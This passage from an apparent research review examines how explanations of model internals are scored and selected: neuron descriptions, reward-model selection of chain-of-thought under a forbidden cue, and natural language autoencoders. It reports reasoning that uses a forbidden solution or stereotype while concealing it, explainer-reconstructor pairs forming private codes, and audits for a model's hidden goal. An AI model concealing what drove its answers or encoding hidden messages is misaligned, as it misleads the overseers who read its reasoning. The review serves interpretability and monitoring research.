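Early use of the database also revealed errors. Choi and colleagues report "bible" neurons that activate on text unrelated to the Bible. They suggest that these neurons may respond to several unrelated concepts, and conclude that a score measuring precision would be useful. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) describes overly broad explanations as a general problem of automated methods.

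*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) uses these descriptions to study how the model handles ethical questions. In the software it relies on, GPT-4o-mini shortens each winning description, an embedding model groups similar ones, and GPT-4o-mini then writes a label for each group. Errors in the winning descriptions can carry over into these labels, which nobody has scored against the neurons' activations.

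### Iterative refinement in NeuronScope

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) replaces best-of-n, which discards the losing candidates' scores, with a procedure that uses earlier scores to write new candidates. GPT-4o first drafts broad descriptions of a neuron and splits them into separate conditions. The system groups similar conditions, so that a neuron with several unrelated triggers gets several explanations, and then refines each explanation in up to five rounds. In each round, GPT-4o writes eight candidates and the system keeps the one with the highest score from a fine-tuned Llama simulator.

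Each explanation can therefore go through 40 scored candidates, or about 200 per neuron for Llama-3.1-8B, whose neurons had about five explanations each. The refinement prompt contains earlier explanations, their scores, and an instruction to improve the best one. It contains no activating texts, so the scores are the only new information GPT-4o receives about the neuron at this stage. If the simulator gives higher scores to a certain kind of wording, the procedure can find that wording faster than random sampling would.

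Liu and colleagues tested 200 neurons in each of four layers in three models. Refinement raised the average score by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer, with only small gains after about five rounds. But refinement was maximising the same kind of simulation score, and the researchers report no separate fidelity check. Picking the best of 40 candidates would raise this score even if the rewrites were random. Liu and colleagues compared the full system with a version without refinement, so the results also don't show whether refinement beats best-of-n with the same number of candidates.

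The NeuronScope paper compares its method with Choi and colleagues' method only through examples. For one neuron, the earlier method's description is names of US cities, usually in connection with a university, and it lists eight cities, including Rolla. NeuronScope gives three explanations: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and the names of populated places anywhere, in any language or script. The first is far narrower than the earlier description, and the last is far broader. A reader can't tell which is right from the descriptions or the simulation score without tests on other place names.

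Refinement also changed how the explanations described activation. In one worked example, "activates when encountering the plus symbol" became "achieves its highest activation when detecting the plus symbol", and a neuron that responded to incomplete code was redescribed as "maximally activated" by it. Such phrases give a reader little information about what the neuron responds to, but they could lead a simulator to predict higher numbers on the relevant tokens. Liu and colleagues did not test whether this happened.

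### Fidelity as a function of n

No published study seems to have plotted an independent measure of fidelity against n for best-of-n selection of neuron or feature descriptions, though several supply parts of such a curve. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025) samples several descriptions of each unit and keeps the one that best separates 100 high-activation texts from 100 low-activation ones. Descriptions with higher scores also better predicted outcomes such as clicks on headlines, which supports the score but doesn't show how the benefit changes with n. *SAGE* (2025) evaluates its explanations by writing new activating texts and by predicting activations on unused data, but it always starts with four explanations.

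*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) reports how the best description score changes by round for neurons in image models. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on these pictures is the score. Over 20 rounds, the best score rose quickly for about five rounds, more slowly until about the fifteenth, and little after that. This is again the score used for selection, and the separate checks cover only the final labels.

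One of those checks tests labels on generated pictures, and by default it uses the same image generator as the selection step. When Zaigrajew and colleagues selected labels with a different generator, the scores on this check fell but stayed above those of competing methods. On a check that used only real images, the two sets of labels did about equally well. The original scores were therefore higher partly because selection and testing used the same generator.

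In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closest to providing the missing curve. They trained an explainer on pairs of better and worse explanations of sparse autoencoder features, and varied how many candidates they chose each pair from. A language model wrote four texts from each candidate, and the candidate's score was the feature's highest activation on any of them. This scoring used real activations, so it avoided simulator errors, but a candidate needed only one text that strongly activated the feature to score well.

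He and colleagues tried pools of 2, 6 and 10 candidates for one layer of Gemma-2-9B and tested the resulting explainers. As the pool grew, the share of newly written texts that activated the feature kept rising. This test is close to the selection score, although it used different prompts. The score on Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test, which is much less closely related to the selection score, kept falling, while the score on their input test stayed roughly level. He and colleagues suggest that a larger pool favors explanations that name a specific trigger and lose the feature's broader meaning.

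Their examples are consistent with this. An explanation for a feature related to the Dart programming language lists a library, a file, a class and two other terms. The text written from it combines all five in one sentence and produces an activation of 136, compared with a maximum of 81 recorded on ordinary text. He and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation is precise. It could also mean that explanations with long lists of triggers score higher, since a text that combines the triggers can activate the feature more strongly than anything the model normally encounters.

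Selection was still useful overall. In another experiment, on Llama-3.1-8B with pools of six, the first round of training raised the output score by 5 percentage points over an explainer that had only learned to imitate existing explanations. The later decline with larger pools is less certain because it was measured at only three pool sizes in one layer. With 300 test features, a score near 70 percent has a standard error of about 2.6 points. In a separate test, four training runs with different random seeds had output scores from 67 to 71. The pool-size experiment also measures how pool size affects training, which can change the explainer in ways that choosing among finished descriptions cannot.

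## Selecting written reasoning with a reward model

When the explanation is a model's written reasoning, each candidate comes with its own answer, so choosing a different explanation can also change the answer. Neuron descriptions don't have this problem, because the neuron stays the same whichever description is selected. With written reasoning, a change in the model's behavior can look like a change in how faithfully the text explains that behavior.

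Ferreira and colleagues tested this kind of selection with values of n from 1 to 16. They put a cue and an instruction not to use it in the prompt. They measured how often the selected responses gave the answer the cue pointed to and how often they acknowledged using the cue.

### Two tasks with a forbidden cue

In the first task, Math Book, the prompt contains a short book of math problems and worked solutions. The model has to solve a problem whose solution is in the book, but is told "Do not use the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." Ferreira and colleagues also wrote a counterfactual version of each prompt that replaces the relevant solution with the solution to a different problem. The difference in accuracy between the two versions shows how much the model relies on the solution.

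One problem asks how long Roy will need to take five tablets if he takes one every 15 minutes. The answer is 60 minutes, because he takes the first one immediately. Without the solution in its prompt, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct multiplied 5 by 15 and answered 75. With the solution, it went through the time of each tablet, as the book does, and answered 60, in steps that read like its own working.

In the second task, BiasQA, the model chooses the pronoun that fits a sentence, such as whether a file clerk thanked a customer for allowing "her" or "him" to help with a reorganization. The prompt includes an instruction not to rely on stereotypes about gender and professions. The counterfactual version replaces "file clerk" with "person". The sentences have no correct answer, so the measure is the share of responses that match the stereotype, which should be about half if the profession has no influence.

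The acknowledgment rate is the share of responses whose text openly uses the cue to justify the answer. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, judged this from the response alone, without the prompt.

The scorers were two open reward models from the Skywork-Reward series, with 8 billion and 27 billion parameters. According to *Skywork-Reward* (2024), both were trained on 80,000 preference pairs, compared with 26 million for the later *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) models.

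Before using the 27B scorer for selection, Ferreira and colleagues checked how it treats responses that acknowledge using the solution. For 200 Math Book problems, they had a model write a wrong response, a correct response that acknowledged using the solution, and a correct response that did not. When the prompt had no instruction about the solutions, both correct responses scored high. When the prompt prohibited using them, only the correct response without the acknowledgment scored high. It is reasonable for a reward model to penalize a response that admits to breaking an instruction, but best-of-n will then prefer a response that breaks the same instruction without saying so.

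### From one response to the best of 16

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the 27B scorer. The first two numeric columns are accuracy for Math Book and the share of stereotyped answers for BiasQA.

| Task and prompt | Cued answer, n = 1 | Cued answer, n = 16 | Acknowledged, n = 1 | Acknowledged, n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math Book, with the solution | 75.2% | 93.6% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
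| Math Book, without it | 56.4% | 78.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| BiasQA, with the profession | 56.7% | 72.4% | 23.3% | 30.3% |
| BiasQA, without it | 49.1% | 51.5% | 9.8% | 8.1% |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that reward models encourage responses that use the cue and hide it, because cued answers increased faster than acknowledgments. The first row seems to fit this conclusion, with accuracy up by 18.4 points and acknowledgment down by 1. However, higher accuracy is not in itself a sign of copying, since selection raised accuracy by 22.2 points in the second row, where the solution was missing. The reward model can evidently identify a good deal of correct mathematics.

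The effect of the solution is the difference between the first two rows. It shrank from 18.8 points at n = 1 to 15.0 at n = 16, partly because selection left fewer mistakes for the solution to correct. At n = 1, the model got 43.6 percent of the problems wrong without the solution, and providing it eliminated 43 percent of those errors. At n = 16, the model got only 21.4 percent wrong, and the solution eliminated 70 percent of those errors. Reliance on the solution therefore fell when measured in points but rose when measured as the share of errors eliminated. For a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, even the difference in points rose, from 11.8 to 17.5.

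The drop in acknowledgment from 2.7 to 1.7 percent is too small to interpret. The reported spreads are 0.6 and 0.8 points, respectively, so a 1-point difference could easily be chance. Acknowledgments were also so rare at n = 1 that selection had almost none to remove.

BiasQA gives stronger evidence that selection increased reliance on the cue. The effect of the profession grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points, while the rate of stereotyped answers without the profession hardly changed. The scorer apparently gives higher scores to responses in which the pronoun fits the stereotype, perhaps because such sentences are more common in its training text and preference data.

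It is less clear whether the selected reasoning also became less open about this. Stereotyped answers rose by 15.7 points and acknowledgments by 7.0. If every acknowledgment came with a stereotyped answer, the share of stereotyped answers that acknowledged the stereotype barely changed, from 41 percent at n = 1 to 42 percent at n = 16. Unacknowledged stereotyped answers would still have risen from 33 to 42 percent of all responses. For the 3B model, openness did decline by this measure, from 49 to 39 percent.

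### What an acknowledgment rate can miss

The model that judged acknowledgments agreed with the researchers' hand labels on 95 percent of 100 Math Book responses and 79 percent of 100 BiasQA responses. Most of its BiasQA errors were false positives. On the counterfactual prompts in the last row of the table, it found acknowledgments of a profession stereotype in 8 to 10 percent of responses, even though "person" had replaced the profession in each sentence. Many of these are probably false positives too, although some of the sentences mention a patient or a procedure, which could still suggest a profession. If the scorer favors responses that the judging model is likely to misclassify this way, the measured acknowledgment rate could change with n even if the true rate doesn't.

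In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) raise a more basic objection. They argue that an explanation that leaves out a cue may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. Three small models did not mention the hint in at least 80 percent of these cases. They then replaced the written reasoning with an ellipsis. In many settings, this changed the answer in more than 20 percent of the cases where the model had not mentioned the hint, so the reasoning had influenced those answers even though it left out the hint.

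The tablet problem fits this description. If the model reached 60 by listing the times, its reasoning describes the steps accurately and omits only where those steps came from. That omission matters to someone checking whether the model obeyed the instruction. An acknowledgment rate works well for that check, but it is a poor measure of fidelity in general.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses and calculated the chance that at least one of k responses mentions the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16 for one model, which they take as evidence of incompleteness. A mention rate of only 13 percent per response would produce this figure if the rate were the same for every question, so it is less impressive than it looks. Still, a pool of 16 often contains a response that discloses the hint, and the selection rule then determines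 whether the reader sees it. When the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, sampling more responses hardly raised the chance of a mention, and selection cannot help when no response in the pool discloses the hint.

The rate also depends on which text the judge reads. Many newer models write a long reasoning trace and then a separate answer for the user. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that such models mentioned hints in about 87.5 percent of traces but only 28.6 percent of answers, based on keywords. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Ferreira and colleagues' models wrote their reasoning and answer as one text, so the distinction did not arise. A scorer that reads only a newer model's final answer could be selecting from texts that already omit most acknowledgments.

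### A comparison that becomes unfair as n grows

Ferreira and colleagues also classified individual responses, counting a response as unfaithful if it gave the cued answer without acknowledging the cue, and if a response to the counterfactual prompt gave a different answer. By this measure, unfaithful responses became steadily more common as n grew, in both tasks and with both scorers.

The measure has a flaw that grows with n. It compares the winner of n responses with a single response drawn at random from the 16 written without the cue. Selection improves only the winner, so the measured rate can rise even if the cue has no effect.

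Suppose the solution in Math Book made no difference and all problems were equally hard. A random response would then be correct 56.4 percent of the time, and a best-of-16 winner 78.6 percent of the time. If no response acknowledged anything, the unfaithful rate would be 0.564 × 0.436, or 24.6 percent, at n = 1 and 0.786 × 0.436, or 34.3 percent, at n = 16. The comparison alone would add nearly 10 points. It could add up to about 22 points, the whole gain in accuracy from selection, if that gain came from problems the model rarely solves in a single attempt.

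The actual averages also limit the possible rate at n = 16. The winner was correct for 93.6 percent of problems and the random counterfactual response for 56.4 percent, so the winner was correct and the counterfactual response incorrect for at least 37.2 percent. At most 1.7 percent acknowledged the solution, so the rate was at least 35.5 percent. The same reasoning gives the limits for a fair comparison, in which the counterfactual response is also the best of 16.

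| Counterfactual response in Math Book, n = 16 | Lowest possible unfaithful rate | Highest possible unfaithful rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random | 35.5% | 43.6% |
| Best of 16 | 13.3% | 21.4% |

The ranges don't overlap, so the random draw added at least 14 points at n = 16. At n = 1 the two comparisons are identical, so the random draw added nothing. The distortion is probably smaller in BiasQA, where selection without the cue barely changed the average share of stereotyped answers. A fair measurement applies the same selection, at the same n, to both prompts.

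### Holding the answer fixed

Even a fair comparison cannot show whether the scorer rates unfaithful explanations higher, because selection changed the answer and the reasoning together. The selected response may omit the cue because the scorer rates reasoning that omits it higher, or because the scorer rates the cued answer higher and most responses with that answer omit the cue. The second would be a problem with the model's behavior rather than with the choice of explanation.

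*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) compares responses that give the same answer but differ in whether they say that a cue changed it. Chua and Evans added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as the statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and kept the questions where the model switched to the suggested answer. They then sampled more responses until they had pairs for the same question and answer that differed in this way. GPT-4o, used in place of a reward model, rated each response from 0 to 10 on how well it followed the user's instructions.

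Excluding ties, the response that concealed the cue won 63 percent of the time for a Gemini model and 71 percent for a Qwen model. Some cues came with a warning not to be biased by them, so a response that disclosed the cue's influence was admitting a failure to follow the warning, as in Math Book. But GPT-4o also chose the concealing response more often when the cue was the professor's opinion, which had no such warning.

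Best-of-n selection greatly amplifies a pairwise preference of this size. Suppose that eight of 16 responses with the same answer disclose the cue, and that both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal spread. If a concealing response outscores a disclosing one 71 percent of the time, the highest-scoring response of the 16 discloses the cue only about 18 percent of the time. This is an extrapolation, since Chua and Evans compared only pairs.

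The preference may depend more on style than on the cue. Disclosing responses tend to be longer and more hesitant, and always picking the shorter response would have selected the concealing one 69 to 82 percent of the time. GPT-4o is also an older model that received a general prompt, and the reward models used to train these systems may behave differently. The reason for the preference matters less to an auditor than its direction, because a scorer that penalizes hesitation will still discard the responses that mention what changed the answer.

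Even among responses with the same answer, written reasoning isn't fully comparable to a neuron description, because each response comes from a separate run of the model, and two runs can reach the same answer in different ways. The highest-scoring reasoning for answer B may be faithful to its own run but misdescribe the run that gave the user B. Someone who needs to explain a particular answer should therefore keep the reasoning that came with it, however low its score.

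### Adding counterfactual information to the scorer's input

The reward model's input does not show how the model reached its answer, and averaging several reward models would not add this information. Ferreira and colleagues supplied some of it by sampling a response to the counterfactual prompt. If its answer differed from the candidate's, they added a disclaimer to the candidate before scoring it. In Math Book the disclaimer reads "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." The reward model needs no retraining, and the only extra computation is sampling the counterfactual responses.

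The first of the two rules tested adds the disclaimer whenever the two answers differ. The second also requires the candidate to give the cued answer, which is the correct one in Math Book and the stereotyped one in BiasQA. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the 27B scorer at n = 16. The gap is the difference between the results with and without the cue under ordinary selection.

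| Selection at n = 16 | Math Book accuracy | Gap closed | BiasQA stereotyped answers | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the cue, no disclaimer | 93.6% | 0% | 72.4% | 0% |
| Disclaimer if the answers differ | 92.3% | 9% | 65.7% | 32% |
| Disclaimer if they differ and the candidate gives the cued answer | 87.5% | 41% | 57.5% | 71% |
| Without the cue, no disclaimer | 78.6% | 100% | 51.5% | 100% |

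The second rule works better because the first also adds disclaimers to candidates that shouldn't have them. In Math Book, a candidate with a wrong answer gets a disclaimer whenever the counterfactual response gives a different answer, even though the candidate is very unlikely to have copied the solution. However, the second rule requires knowing in advance which answer the cue favors. In Math Book this is the correct answer, so anyone able to apply the rule would not need a reward model to find it.

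Ferreira and colleagues added the disclaimer to every response to check whether its wording alone explained the improvement. This did little to close the gap. The control is weak because a disclaimer that lowers all scores by the same amount can't change which response scores highest. Adding the same number of disclaimers to randomly chosen responses would have better tested whether the original disclaimers were on the right responses.

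The repair reduces use of the cue but does not make responses much more likely to acknowledge it. Under the second rule, the acknowledgment rate in the selected responses was 1.8 percent in Math Book and 29.0 percent in BiasQA, almost the same as without the repair. This is because the repair adds the same disclaimer to candidates that acknowledge the cue and candidates that conceal it. A rule meant to select faithful explanations would have to treat the two differently, for example by adding the disclaimer only to responses that don't already acknowledge the cue. Ferreira and colleagues avoided using a judge model to detect acknowledgments during training, because training could then exploit the judge's errors.

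Each disclaimer also depends on a single counterfactual response, which Ferreira and colleagues drew separately for each candidate in best-of-n. This causes errors in both directions. If the model can solve a problem half the time without the book, an honest correct response still has a 50 percent chance of getting the disclaimer. Some of the 6.1-point drop in Math Book accuracy may therefore come from rejecting honest responses.

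Selection can also have the opposite effect, by finding copied solutions that avoided the disclaimer by luck. Suppose the model solves a problem only 20 percent of the time without the book, and 12 of its 16 candidates copied the solution. Each of the 12 has a 20 percent chance of avoiding the disclaimer, so the chance that at least one avoids it is 93 percent. The scorer can then select a copied solution that has no disclaimer, and a larger n makes this more likely. Comparing each answer with all 16 counterfactual responses, and treating candidates with the same answer alike, would remove this luck.

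This method requires a good counterfactual prompt, and someone has to suspect a particular cue before writing one. Replacing a profession with "person" can leave other clues behind. In one BiasQA sentence, a dental assistant tells a patient that a procedure is about to start, and the sentence still describes a clinic after the replacement. If the remaining words lead the model to the same stereotyped answer, the answers match and no disclaimer appears. A replacement can also change too much, so that the answers differ for reasons unrelated to the cue. Ferreira and colleagues suggest having a language model find suspect attributes in a prompt and rewrite them, but leave this to future work.

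### Training on the same scores

Ferreira and colleagues also used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten responses to each prompt. The table shows the results with the 27B scorer when the model always chooses its most likely next token.

| Task and prompt | Cued answer before training | Cued answer after training |
|---|---|---|
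| Math Book, with the solution | 74.8% | 81.6% |
| Math Book, without it | 56.7% | 57.7% |
| BiasQA, with the profession | 60.3% | 65.9% |
| BiasQA, without it | 55.6% | 48.4% |

In Math Book, best-of-16 selection improved accuracy more when the solution was missing, while training improved it almost only when the solution was available. The model seems to have learned to use the book rather than to solve problems. Acknowledgment also rose, from 1.6 to 4.3 percent, but this increase is less than half the 6.8-point gain in accuracy.

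Classifying individual responses is also fairer here, because the same trained model answers both versions of the prompt in the same way. In BiasQA, unfaithful responses rose from 13.7 to 20.8 percent with the 27B scorer but stayed at 13.2 percent with the 8B one. In Math Book, they rose slightly with the 27B scorer, from 24.8 to 27.2 percent.

When disclaimers were part of the scoring, the BiasQA figure for the 27B scorer fell to 10.7 percent under the first rule and 12.3 percent under the second, both lower than before training. The first rule did much better here than in best-of-n, possibly because all ten candidates were compared with the same counterfactual response. With only two possible pronouns, the disclaimer went to all the candidates that disagreed with that response and no others, so training consistently favored the answer the model gave without the profession. In Math Book,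 the first rule did not help with the 27B scorer, and 28.3 percent of responses remained unfaithful. The second rule lowered the figure to 23.6 percent.

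## Scoring activation descriptions by reconstruction

In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method Anthropic published in May 2026, an explainer turns a model's activation into a short English text, and a second model, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from the text. The text is scored by how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original, so the score depends on the explained model's internal state, whereas a reward model receives only text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the method relies on reconstruction because nobody knows for certain what an activation encodes, so there is no correct description to compare the text with.

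### From reconstruction error to reward

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start both the explainer and the reconstructor as copies of the model they want to explain, and they scale every activation to length 1. If h is the activation and R(z) is the vector rebuilt from explanation z, the reward is −‖h − R(z)‖², the negative squared error. They report overall quality as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

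FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean).

An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no improvement on always guessing the average activation.

Suppose there are two activations, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), with two numbers each instead of the thousands in real activations. Their mean is (0.8, 0), and each lies at a squared distance of 0.36 from it. If the reconstructions are (0.8, 0.4) and (0.8, −0.2), the squared errors are 0.04 and 0.16, which average 0.10. The FVE is 1 − 0.10/0.36, or about 0.72. Getting the first number right adds nothing to the FVE, because the mean already matches it.

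Suppose the first activation comes from a passage that describes the court of Korea's Joseon dynasty but never mentions King Sejong, and the explainer writes three candidate descriptions. The reconstructions in this example are invented.

| Explanation | Reconstruction | Squared error | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Joseon court history, mentions King Sejong" | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.01 | +0.22 |
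| "East Asian history" | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.04 | +0.19 |
| "A cookery book" | (0.8, −0.2) | 0.64 | −0.41 |

Best-of-3 would return the first explanation, including its false statement about the king. For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead use GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each candidate's reward with the rewards of the others in its group. GRPO would make the first two explanations more likely and the third less likely.

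Training the explainer on reconstruction scores puts much stronger pressure on it than best-of-n does. The baseline run in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* scored about a million explanations. The reconstructor also keeps learning from the explainer's latest texts, so the two models can develop new errors together, whereas training against a fixed scorer can only exploit errors that already exist.

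Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also apply a logarithm to the reward, which would not affect best-of-n but does affect training. If the reward is minus the logarithm of the error, the explanation with the false king gets four times the boost of the vague but true one, whereas without the logarithm they get nearly the same boost. In informal experiments, removing the logarithm slowed training but gave better-written explanations at the same FVE.

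### A mixed record as reconstruction improved

Before reinforcement learning, the explainer and reconstructor learn from texts in which Claude Opus 4.5 guesses what a model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. This warm start gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs ended up producing garbled text even though FVE kept rising.

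With the warm start, explanations became more informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models in five settings where they knew what the activation should contain, and performance improved in all five as FVE rose. Some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's improvement from 83 to 86 percent on one classification test. That NLA had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of the five tests, so FVE is a poor way to compare NLAs for different models.

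The rate of false claims about the passage stayed high and roughly constant throughout training, while writing quality fell steadily. More specific claims were less accurate. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* (2026) reports that, for Opus 4.6, the passage supported 64 percent of claims about themes, 28 percent of claims about named entities and 24 percent of claims about details.

Explanations with this many errors can still be useful. Anthropic gave an automated auditor a model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. Without access to the training data, the auditor found the goal in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with an NLA and in under 3 percent without one. Anthropic's staff look for themes in the explanations rather than relying on single claims, and try to confirm what they find by other methods.

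In one such confirmation, Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The explanation of its activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and changed related words, ran both versions of the explanation through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house". In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that such experiments show a causal connection. But they point out that in a similar experiment, the added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may simply respond as if the prompt had contained it.

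Later experiments on smaller models had worse results. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* describes an NLA for Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B, trained on a fifth of the usual number of documents. Claude Opus 4.8 checked the claims in 1,000 explanations against the passages. During reinforcement learning, FVE rose from 0.61 to 0.70, but the share of claims that were true of the passage fell from 21 to 7.6 percent. The error rate can therefore rise during training, even though it stayed flat in Anthropic's experiments.

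*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* followed 12 training runs on Qwen3-8B. Every test score rose in the first 100 iterations. After that, explanations became less informative about when a passage was written and how the model had solved a mathematics problem, while reconstruction kept improving. Scores on two other tests, involving secret words and artificially injected concepts, continued to rise for most of training. Overoptimization therefore affected only some kinds of information. A likely reason is that explanations have a length limit (150 tokens in these runs), so details that help reconstruction can displace information that would help an auditor.

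### Testing for hidden codes

An explainer and reconstructor trained together could develop a private code, in which odd phrasing carries information that a reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting explanations and measuring how much FVE fell. Paraphrasing, reordering the bullet points and translating into French each lowered FVE only slightly, and the drops did not grow during training. Summarizing the text or removing its contradictions lowered FVE much more, but these changes also remove information.

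In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) ran similar tests on a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Dingeto's score is based on the cosine similarity between the original and rebuilt vectors, adjusted so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Change to the explanation | Share of the score that remained |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Mask function words such as "the" | 85% |
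| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Mask content words | 4% |

The reconstructor therefore relies on meaning more than on exact phrasing. But paraphrasing doesn't rule out a code made of false claims. If the explainer regularly names the wrong king to signal a particular kind of court history, a French translation will still name that king.

Dingeto found codes like this in small models trained on stories with a fixed template, where every fact is known. One story was about Mia, a forest and a compass, but the explanation, which scored 0.94, had Mia at the market with a mirror. Replacing "market" with another place lowered the score by 0.10, while replacing the correct name, "Mia", lowered it by only 0.01, so the reconstructor had learned to use the false word. Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training.

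A second reconstructor, trained without the first pair's explanations, helped detect the coded words. Between 53 and 89 percent of them affected the original reconstructor's score, but only 8 to 23 percent affected the second's, while true words kept their influence.

These models were tiny and the stories artificial, so the experiment shows that codes can arise from ordinary training but doesn't show that they are common. Denamganaï (2026) looked for private conventions in two published NLAs in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. On explanations from Qwen2.5-7B, a reconstructor from another NLA family did no worse than the original. For Gemma-3-12B, the original reconstructor did better than the other one when the explanations kept their exact wording, which suggests that this NLA had developed some private conventions.

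### False details that help reconstruction

A false statement can also help reconstruct an activation without serving as a code. Šekrst and Geld distinguish between identifying an activation and describing it. For example, a description that names a Joseon king whom the passage never mentions is wrong, but it helps identify the activation by narrowing the subject to Korean court history.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor could catch false claims by deleting claims one at a time and measuring the increase in error. Deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the passage raised it more than deleting unrelated ones. These differences held on average but were noisy within individual passages, so the reconstructor was only a weak check on any single claim.

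Dingeto tested 1,517 specific claims from the published Qwen2.5-7B NLA by replacing them with false alternatives instead of deleting them. Only about 2 percent of the replacements lowered the score by more than 0.05. This understates how much the reconstructor uses specific claims, because the method isn't sensitive and, in a control test, detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. Even so, most single details could be wrong with little effect on the score.

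An independent experiment from July 2026 seems to show the opposite. Its author trained an NLA on Qwen 3.6-27B, raising FVE from 0.185 to 0.413, but a language-model judge found that about 90 percent of the specific claims in its explanations were unsupported by the passage. The author then rewrote 400 explanations in two ways. Replacing names, numbers and quotations with others of the same kind lowered FVE by 0.219 on average, compared with 0.072 for replacing topics and style while keeping the specifics. In one explanation, changing Bing Maps to Stripe and Redmond to Austin lowered FVE by 0.89, while changing the topic from geography to finance lowered it by 0.003. On Anthropic's published NLAs, the two kinds of rewrite lowered FVE by an average of 0.394 and 0.103, respectively.

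The two experiments are compatible because Dingeto changed one claim at a time, leaving the others to identify the activation, while the Qwen 3.6-27B experiment changed all the specifics at once. It also changed quotations, which often include the last words of the passage. *Some observations about NLA explanations* (2026) found that the last paragraph of an explanation, which describes the final token, matters far more to reconstruction than the first two paragraphs combined. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders?*, an NLA trained to write only that last paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67, compared with 0.70 for full explanations. A high score can therefore come largely from naming a word the reader can already see in the passage.

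### Good scores without reading the activation

If an explanation can score well by describing the passage, the explainer may not need the activation. One test used published NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B on about 900 competition mathematics problems. The explainer received the activation from just before the model gave its answer. A language model that had only the problem and the answer invented descriptions in the same style. The real explanations reconstructed the activation no better than the invented ones could.

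The explainers may still have used the activations. An activation encodes much of the preceding text, so an accurate explanation may contain the same information as a good guess from the text. But this means a high score is no evidence that an explanation reveals hidden reasoning. If an explanation lists the steps of a calculation, the explainer may have derived them from its own guess at the problem.

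In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) had already found the same weakness in earlier methods for describing activations. It was possible to do well on popular benchmarks without access to the internals of the model being explained.

There is evidence that NLA explanations can help a model answer questions about a text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blog author's age group, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it received NLA explanations than when it received the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so the clues were in the text. The explanations revealed information that Qwen3-8B had picked up but did not report when asked.

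Reconstruction can also succeed when almost everything in the explanation is false. In another experiment from *How robust are natural language autoencoders?*, Claude wrote deliberately false texts for the warm start. FVE began at 0.33 and rose to 0.68 during reinforcement learning, almost as high as with a warm start on truthful texts. At the end, only 0.7 percent of the claims in the explanations were true of the passage. The false texts usually quoted the final word correctly, which probably accounts for part of the score.

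The same study found that reinforcement learning removes content that doesn't help reconstruction. When every warm-start text ended with a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage, the explainer dropped the sentence within 100 iterations. So training on reconstruction filters out useless statements, but not false ones that help the reconstructor.

Denamganaï proves a general version of this point. Suppose the explainer consistently swaps the words "dog" and "cat", and the reconstructor swaps them back before rebuilding the activation. Every reconstruction score stays the same, but a person who takes the text at face value will confuse dogs with cats. Even a perfect reconstruction score therefore doesn't guarantee that a reader will learn the right thing from the text. The proof shows only that such a mismatch is possible, and the warm start and the KL penalty make a wholesale change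 of vocabulary unlikely in practice.

### A reward for checked facts

The reward in the Qwen 3.6-27B experiment had a second term, the share of names, numbers and other specific details in an explanation that also appear in the source passage. If an explanation mentions Jake and the number 17, and only Jake is in the passage, the term equals 0.5.

| Further training steps | Share of details found in the passage | FVE |
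|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.124 | 0.413 |
| 400 | 0.268 | 0.417 |
| 800 | 0.417 | 0.419 |

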